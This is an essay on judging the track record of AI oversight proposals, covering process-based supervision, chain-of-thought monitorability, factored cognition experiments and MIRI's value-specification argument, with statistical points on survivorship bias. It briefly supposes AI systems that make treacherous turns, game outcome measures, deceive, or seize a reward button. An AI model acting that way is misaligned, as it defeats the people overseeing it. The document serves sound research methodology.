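In 2025, the online announcement of Korbak and colleagues' paper on monitorability set off an argument about what safety researchers used to want. One commenter recalled a consensus, a couple of years earlier, that developers should prefer process-based to outcome-based reinforcement learning. The commenter quoted papers by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They also quoted Anthropic, which had said in a statement of its views on safety that process-oriented learning might be "the most promising path to training safe and transparent systems". In the commenter's account, safety researchers had drawn some kind of line, and developers crossed it once outcome-based training worked better.

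Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind remembered no such line. He thought perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people there had been keen on process-based training for safety reasons. He said many people at OpenAI had explicitly wanted outcome-based training for safety reasons, because it kept training pressure off the chain of thought. He didn't know what had happened at Anthropic, but would have been surprised if the idea had been central there. Another participant also remembered that most safety researchers hadn't held the line, but said some had tried to.

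The quoted documents show that people at three companies publicly argued for process-based training, but not how many of their colleagues agreed. Shah's numbers are from memory, and nobody in the exchange cited a survey from the time. Both accounts of OpenAI could be true, since a company can publish a paper recommending a method that many of its staff dislike.

The participants also had different methods in mind. The OpenAI staff Shah remembered were worried about rewarding written reasoning, but he favoured MONA, which does not require that. He said he would never have opposed outcome-based training on short tasks with checkable answers. He cared about long tasks whose results are hard to judge.

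The table scores three later developments against four claims that someone might remember supporters of these positions making.

| Recalled claim | Outcome-trained models performed better | Their reasoning stayed readable enough to reveal misbehaviour | GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes makes reasoning hard to understand | Neither | Failure so far | Some support, if outcome training was the cause |
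| Process-based training can match the performance of outcome-based training | Failure | Neither | Neither |
| Keeping training pressure off the chain of thought keeps it readable | Neither | Some support | Some evidence against, if there was no such pressure |
| Rewarding outcomes is dangerous on long tasks that are hard to judge | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Critics who want to call process-based supervision a failure can cite its claim about performance, while defenders can cite its claim about long tasks. Evidence that reasoning is readable can also be interpreted in different ways. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading chains of thought "has proven effective for detecting misbehavior". This counts against the expectation that outcome training would make reasoning opaque, but it supports those who wanted to leave the reasoning alone.

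Korbak and colleagues wrote that in 2018, just after OpenAI released its game-playing system OpenAI Five, many people in AI safety expected future systems to be opaque agents trained by reinforcement learning. By this account, readable reasoning was a lucky surprise. People who remember Ought's plans for legible reasoning could call it a prediction that came true. Both accounts may be accurate because they describe different people.

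Arguments about what a proposal claimed should be easier to settle in future. Korbak and colleagues signed a dated recommendation, so their endorsement is on record. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended developing standards for measuring monitorability and using it as a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. Guan and colleagues propose a metric and a set of tests. If developers set the test and the acceptable score before training a model, they can't easily redefine "readable" afterwards.

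### What did MIRI say about human values?

A similar argument, about AI alignment more generally, began in 2023. Because GPT-4 usually did what people meant, some people concluded that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been wrong to think AI would struggle to understand human values. MIRI's researchers replied that they had never thought this, and that they had expected a capable AI to understand human values without caring about them.

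Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted that reply but said it left something out. He distinguished three problems:

- **Understanding.** The AI knows what people value.
- **Identification.** People have a function they can consult that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- **Motivation.** The AI tries to bring about the outcomes that people value.

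Understanding doesn't guarantee identification, because an AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett argued that MIRI had described both identification and motivation as hard. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to questions about right and wrong, so he thought MIRI should conclude that identification is easier than the organization had suggested.

He had good evidence for his reading. In 2016 MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he mentioned was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

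MIRI's side also has a strong case. Soares said he had long thought most of the problem was pointing a powerful AI at any target at all, not choosing the target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, wrote in 2024 that people were misrepresenting his 2007 essay about a badly specified wish. He said the essay was about how complex human values are, and therefore how much an AI's goals have to include. He thought alignment would still be too hard even with a perfect evaluator, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue what the evaluator rates highly. If the evaluator were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

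MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports part of each account. It called writing out an operator's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. It also said that working out the intended goals isn't enough, because people must deliberately build a system to pursue them. So MIRI didn't consider motivation the only hard part, though it is wrong to say that it expected AI not to understand people. The agenda also suggested that AI could learn values from data, so a model that learned a lot about values this way counts less against MIRI than it first appears.

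GPT-4's answers are decent evidence about identification on ordinary questions and very little evidence about motivation. Whether they are enough for identification depends on the standard. Some critics replied that small errors in a specification become dangerous when a system optimises much harder. Barnett thought that requiring better than human judgement was unreasonable and inconsistent with the standard implied by MIRI's essays. The critics' point seems right as a warning about future systems, but if it sets a higher standard than the earlier essays did, the critics should say so.

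Both sides openly revised something. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. A year after his post, Barnett said his wording had been careless and restated one of his main ideas. He wrote that around 2015, many people writing about AI safety feared that an AI would rigidly follow a flawed goal, but that language models usually follow instructions as users intend. He said this was not identical to his original post, so readers can judge the two claims separately.

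### When changing a claim is honest

A rule against ever revising a claim would stop researchers from learning. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a better test. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, describes a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. All programmes face facts they can't explain, so making adjustments is no disgrace. A progressive programme predicts new facts, while a degenerating one only accommodates facts that people already know. (A degenerating programme has nothing to do with a degenerate implementation.)

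Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Lakatos contrasts this with Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. It happened in Russia, and Marxists explained why afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he held that a theory progresses if each new version predicts something unexpected that the old version did not, and some of these predictions turn out to be true.

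The questions for a revised oversight proposal are whether the new claim rules out something the old one allowed, and whether it was stated before the result. Prover-estimator debate does well on both. It changed the 2018 debate game because of a known failure and added the condition that an honest debater's argument must be stable. If well-trained honest debaters kept losing with stable arguments, that would count against the new claim. The claim was published before anyone had tried the protocol with highly capable models, so it is a fair revision that still lacks confirmation. By contrast, saying now that amplification "was really about using models to improve models" rules out almost nothing, because the description fits whether the improved models are honest or deceptive.

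Becoming more precise is also legitimate. Lakatos's example from mathematics is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The formula fails for this solid, but it is still worth keeping for the solids where it works, and the exception helps mathematicians say which those are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought that mathematical concepts often start out vague and become precise through this kind of argument. The early oversight proposals were vague too, and their authors can reasonably sharpen them. It would be drift to pretend that the original version had already excluded the exception.

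Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, because they may take decades to produce successful predictions. He also thought honesty required keeping the record public. Supporters of an oversight proposal can therefore keep working on it after disappointing results, as long as they don't hide those results.

### Criteria written in advance

Forecasters avoid many of these arguments by writing resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. Christiano's 2023 predictions had none, so some are still hard to score.

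*Thoughts on process-based supervision* separately considers whether the method solves the particular problem it addresses, what happens to other alignment problems, and how large the alignment tax is. That particular problem doesn't include "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to stop. It also predicts a very large alignment tax for AI systems capable enough that alignment really matters. A negative tax in school and competition mathematics doesn't refute this prediction, which is about much more capable systems.

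The criteria below follow each proposal's published safety argument, so someone could have written them before the later techniques appeared. The numbers are illustrative. Each experiment also needs control systems that get the same amount of computation but lack the distinguishing mechanism.

| Proposal | Required design | Supports the safety claim | Counts against it | Has no bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
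| Amplification | Each new model helps people supervise the next for at least five rounds, on work that only outside specialists can judge | The last model is at most 5 percentage points less honest than the first, and the control loses more than 10 | The last model is more than 10 points less honest than the first | One round with a fixed judge, or success where a program checks the answers |
| Factored cognition | Contributors see only their own sub-tasks, and people can read every message | A misleading hint in the main task does at most half as much damage as in the control, and reviewers find at least 80% of planted errors | The hint does as much damage as in the control, or reviewers find fewer than half of the errors | A good answer from one long chain of thought |
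| Process-based supervision (Ought) | People judge short steps without using outcomes, and hidden computation is small | The system games a flawed outcome measure at most half as often as the control | It games the measure as often as the control | Higher accuracy, or step labels computed from outcomes |
| Process-based supervision (Karnofsky) | Supervisors rate actions before anyone carries them out, and consequences never affect training | The system manipulates later results at most half as often as the control | It does so as often as the control | Better written solutions to mathematics problems |

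The gap between support and failure allows for random variation in the measured rates. If two models are each honest 90% of the time and specialists check 1,000 cases per model, the measured rates will differ by more than about 2.6 points only one time in twenty. A loss of 7 points in amplification would probably be real, but under these criteria it would count as neither support nor failure.

Experimenters should report performance and cost separately, so that a good score can't make up for a failed safety test. They should also name the judges and set a deadline. If nobody has run a qualifying experiment by then, the result is "untested", and neither supporters nor critics can count it as evidence for their side.

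These thresholds were set in 2026, after the results of MONA and the experiment on factored decomposition were public. Announcing that those experiments passed would be a kind of goalpost drift, because anyone can choose a threshold that a known result meets. The criteria are a fair test only of experiments that nobody has run yet.

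## Survivorship and one-sided counting in scoring early signals

Criteria written in advance can settle what a proposal has to achieve, but people still choose which proposals and experiments to score, often after learning which techniques succeeded. An early signal is an observation that someone took as a sign that a proposal would become usable, at a time when nobody could yet run it in full. People usually compile lists of early signals that "proved right" by starting from a successful technique and looking back for anything that resembled it.

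In 2019 Ought had two projects on factored cognition. In one, a program used the language model GPT-2 to break up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools has the latest founding date. It sent the sub-questions to Google, combined the results, and answered about 30% of the questions in its dataset correctly. In the other project, people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time. AI agents now search the web much as the GPT-2 program did, so a history of agents could easily include that program as an early signal. It would probably leave out the film-review project, which has no popular successor, even though only that project tested whether people can supervise reasoning in isolated steps.

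Statisticians call this survivorship bias. It doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, because signals without a successful relative simply don't come to mind.

### How many matches would chance produce?

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose someone compares 40 early signals with five later techniques, and any technique has a 15% chance of looking similar to any signal. The chance that a signal matches at least one technique is

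1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

so about 22 of the 40 signals will find a match with no foresight at all. If the author writes up those 22 and drops the other 18, readers see a perfect record.

The expected number of matches depends on how loose the comparison is and how many techniques have appeared.

| Chance that a technique looks similar | Matches among 40 signals, 5 techniques | Matches among 40 signals, 10 techniques |
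|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22 | 32 |
| 5% | 9 | 16 |
| 1% | 2 | 4 |

If the comparison is loose, the record improves just because time passes and developers invent more techniques. Even a complete list with 26 matches would not be impressive, since chance alone would usually produce between 16 and 28 if the matches were independent. Real matches aren't independent, because a broad technique such as "models check other models" resembles many signals at once, which makes unusually high counts even more common.

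The calculation doesn't show that any particular signal was lucky. Some researchers surely did foresee what happened, but a long list of matches is a poor way to identify them.

### Programming in relay

Lists of early signals seldom include the direct tests of factored cognition with people. Goldhaber and Evans ran one in late 2018, with input from Ought, and describe it in *Solving math problems by relay* (2020). Volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One problem was to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each volunteer worked for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when a volunteer found the right answer.

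The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans thought one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many relays therefore ended before they had a fair chance, and only 25 had more than five players. But the longest relay had 41 players and still failed, with a bug in one line of code that nobody managed to find in ten minutes.

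A participant later recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person, and say they made no rigorous comparison. When a reader asked what this implied about factored cognition, Goldhaber answered that there wasn't much to conclude, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software might explain the result. He added that if the relays had gone well, the next step might have been competitions between teams.

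He was right not to conclude much, but the experiment's lack of context isolation is a better reason than the software. Relay players could see the whole problem and everyone's notes. Anyone who doesn't count the success of chain of thought as evidence for factored cognition, because chain of thought lacks isolation, shouldn't count the relay results as evidence against it either. The participant's experience suggests that self-contained pieces would have helped.

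### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) came much closer to the proposal in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*:

1. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.
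3. Judges saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step.
4. An argument passed only if every step passed.

The main analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. For comparison, some judges saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims. The table includes a few more arguments for those two comparisons.

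| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps, with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges of single steps caught nearly all the false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose how to combine the estimates, and how high they had to be, after seeing the data. Two other reasonable settings reduced single-step accuracy to 59% and 55%. The judges in the claim-only row saw nothing but the claim and still scored 55%, which gives some idea of how much this tuning helped. Ought called the method "brittle", even for arguments of only one to five steps, and could not show that adding subclaims made a significant difference.

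The judges wrongly accepted a claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about the film's spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges didn't notice that no subclaim tied the excitement to the politics. The expert arguing against the claim could reply only with quotations, so could not tell the judges that evidence was missing. Under one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

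Ought disclosed the study's other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims and arguments, knowing what the experiment was for. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, although the researchers tried to prevent this and excluded judgements from people who said it had affected them.

This is a partial implementation of factored cognition, since isolation was in place. It gives the safety claim a little support, because people who saw only fragments could reject some bad arguments. But that support comes from settings that might not work on new data.

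### The results that never came

Ought next hoped to show that deeper arguments made judges more accurate, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Stuhlmüller had earlier acknowledged that Ought's experiments were small and that larger ones were needed.

Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The post's only comment is from Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in alignment discussions, who asked in about 2023 whether this was Ought's final update. He said that the experiments hadn't seemed very conclusive to him and that he could find nothing more recent. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition.

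*Ought*, LessWrong's index of posts about the organisation, shows that Ought was writing about automating reasoning about the future by November 2020. A month later it was looking for people to test a research assistant based on GPT-3, and in 2022 it presented its assistant, Elicit.

This change of direction is weak evidence that factored cognition had failed. The human experiments may have been discouraging, but GPT-3 had also made it possible to give sub-tasks to a model instead of paying people to do them. Ought also continued to argue for supervising small steps. Whatever the reason for the change, the experiments with deeper arguments, which would have been the best test, did not appear.

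### Wentworth's case against factorization

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody should have needed these experiments. He said his post was a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions rather than his considered view, but it contains serious arguments.

Wentworth drew his main evidence from ordinary working life. Companies have every reason to divide intellectual work cleanly, but in his experience they usually can't. For example, a business owner who is also a legal expert will usually write a better contract than an owner who knows what it should achieve working with a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on an assembly line. But a general method for supervising AI has to handle almost every sub-problem, and one that people can't divide may ruin the whole result. If 99% of sub-problems divide cleanly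 and a task has 100 of them, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%.

He also thought very large trees would have their own problem. Someone deep in Christiano's endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves might return a wrong but very persuasive message, and others may pass it upwards in good faith. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top.

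Rohin Shah answered that copies of a model differ from employees. They can all be trying to do the same task, so there is less office politics. A carefully designed way of working together takes the same effort to develop for one copy as for a million. If each copy can consult two others, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of about 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies no human organisation has tried.

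Wentworth accepted the point about reusing a way of working, but said that if so much depended on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. He was unconvinced by the point about size, because organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and anyone can defend any idea by saying that things might change at a scale nobody has tried. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups at least slightly outperform smaller ones.

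Wei Dai objected that economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of organisations to their members' conflicting interests, a problem that copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who shared a goal. Another participant described a shared house that charged residents a dollar for each one-in-a-million risk of catching covid. The residents trusted one another, but needed a quick way to convey how costly each activity was to the others. These examples suggest that shared goals remove only some of the difficulty of coordination.

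The reply about size has some merit, because a small trial can't test strategies that only a large tree could use. MAKER completed a million moves, but its designers supplied the decomposition, so its success is compatible with both Wentworth's view and Shah's.

Wentworth also complained that, as far as he knew, a popular AI safety course taught newcomers two papers that got decent results by choosing tasks that were easy to divide and supplying the divisions, but didn't mention Ought's experiment. If he was right, the reading list had the same survivorship bias as a list of successful early signals. But he also used the record unevenly, since the experiment he had in mind was the relay, which did not isolate the sub-tasks.

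### When is it fair to excuse a failure?

A comment on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* gives another reason not to read much into disappointing trials. The commenter was probably Shah again, since they were drafting a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, which he wrote. They didn't expect a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, and thought Ought hadn't expected it either. They said Ought had tried "the thing that, if successful, would allow us to build a safety story", rather than looking for a test whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

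Whether this is a good excuse depends on how likely success was. Let *s*₁ be the chance that a trial succeeds if factored cognition works, and *s*₀ the chance if it doesn't. Success multiplies the odds that factored cognition works by *s*₁/*s*₀, and failure multiplies them by (1 − *s*₁)/(1 − *s*₀). Failure would mean almost nothing only if *s*₁ and *s*₀ were nearly equal, and success could then mean a lot only if both were very small. The table gives two invented examples, starting from a probability of 0.20 that factored cognition works.

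| Trial | *s*₁ | *s*₀ | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot, such as a very hard textbook exercise | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Easy demonstration | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Ought's strategy makes sense for long shots. Shah also recorded his doubts before anyone played the relay game, predicting that ten-minute turns would make one hard problem take more than 50 times as long, so he wasn't inventing an excuse afterwards. But if people expect a trial to go well and would dismiss a failure, they should give the idea very little credit for a success.

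Failures still add up as evidence even when each one can be fairly excused. One failed long shot lowers belief only from 0.20 to 0.19, but 20 independent failures lower it to about 0.08. Someone who excuses each failure and then forgets it will miss the cumulative drop.

### Psychology's conceptual replications

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with replication. A direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. In *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* (2012), Pashler and Harris argued that relying on conceptual replications "interacts insidiously with publication bias" and can produce a literature that seems to confirm effects that don't exist. They were responding to psychologists who had argued that the rarity of direct replications didn't matter, because conceptual ones were common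 and were an even better test.

Researchers can publish a successful conceptual replication as confirmation, but blame a failed one on the new procedure and leave it unpublished. Suppose 40 laboratories each try a new variation on an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. About two will appear to find the effect, and readers may never hear of the other 38. Even published failures aren't simple to interpret. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, ask whether a failed replication would falsify the original result, or the theory that predicted it.

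A later AI technique is at best a conceptual replication of an oversight proposal. If it does well, supporters can say that the idea was right, and if it does badly, they can say that nobody implemented the idea properly. The second claim is sometimes correct, since judging a programme that nobody delivered is a Type III error. But people are counting one-sidedly when they credit a proposal with the successes of techniques that only loosely resemble it while excusing the failures of techniques that follow it closely.

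Critics can do the reverse. The table shows how a biased supporter and a biased critic might each count the same four results for factored cognition, and how they would count them if both admitted only experiments with isolated sub-tasks.

| Result | Isolated sub-tasks | Biased supporter | Biased critic | One rule for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought makes models more accurate | No | Success | Leaves it out | Leave it out |
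| Relay players solve 4 of 40 problems | No | Leaves it out | Failure | Leave it out |
| Judges of single steps reach 69% accuracy, with settings chosen afterwards | Yes | Success | Failure | Slight support for the safety claim |
| Isolated sub-questions weaken a misleading hint but lose much of the benefit of reasoning | Yes | Success | Failure | Support for the safety claim, mixed for capability |

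The supporter counts three successes out of three and the critic three failures out of three, although neither has misreported a single result.

### Keeping score fairly

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that people could trade examples for and against factorization for ever. They asked instead what preregistration and institutional memory would look like in alignment research. For early signals, a reasonable procedure would be:

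1. List the signals before anyone knows the outcomes. Where it is too late for that, take every item in a dated source up to a chosen day. LessWrong's index of posts about Ought would do, since it includes the relays and the film reviews as well as Elicit.
2. Write down the claim that each signal is supposed to support. Score capability and safety claims separately, using resolution criteria like those proposed earlier.
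3. Fix the matching rule, which should require the proposal's distinguishing mechanism. Give descriptions of the later techniques to someone who doesn't know how well they worked, and let that person decide which ones match.
4. Keep every signal in the final count, including failures. If nobody followed a signal up, record it as untested.
5. Apply the same rule to decoys, which are unrelated proposals from the same period. The number that match is an estimate of what chance would produce.

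Suppose, again for illustration, that 26 of 40 signals match a later technique under a loose rule, and so do 22 of 40 decoys. If the matches are independent, chance alone would give the signals a lead of four or more about one time in five. Now suppose a strict rule leaves nine matching signals and two matching decoys. Chance alone would favour the signals at least this strongly only about one time in 40, so the nine close matches are much better evidence of foresight than the 26 loose ones.
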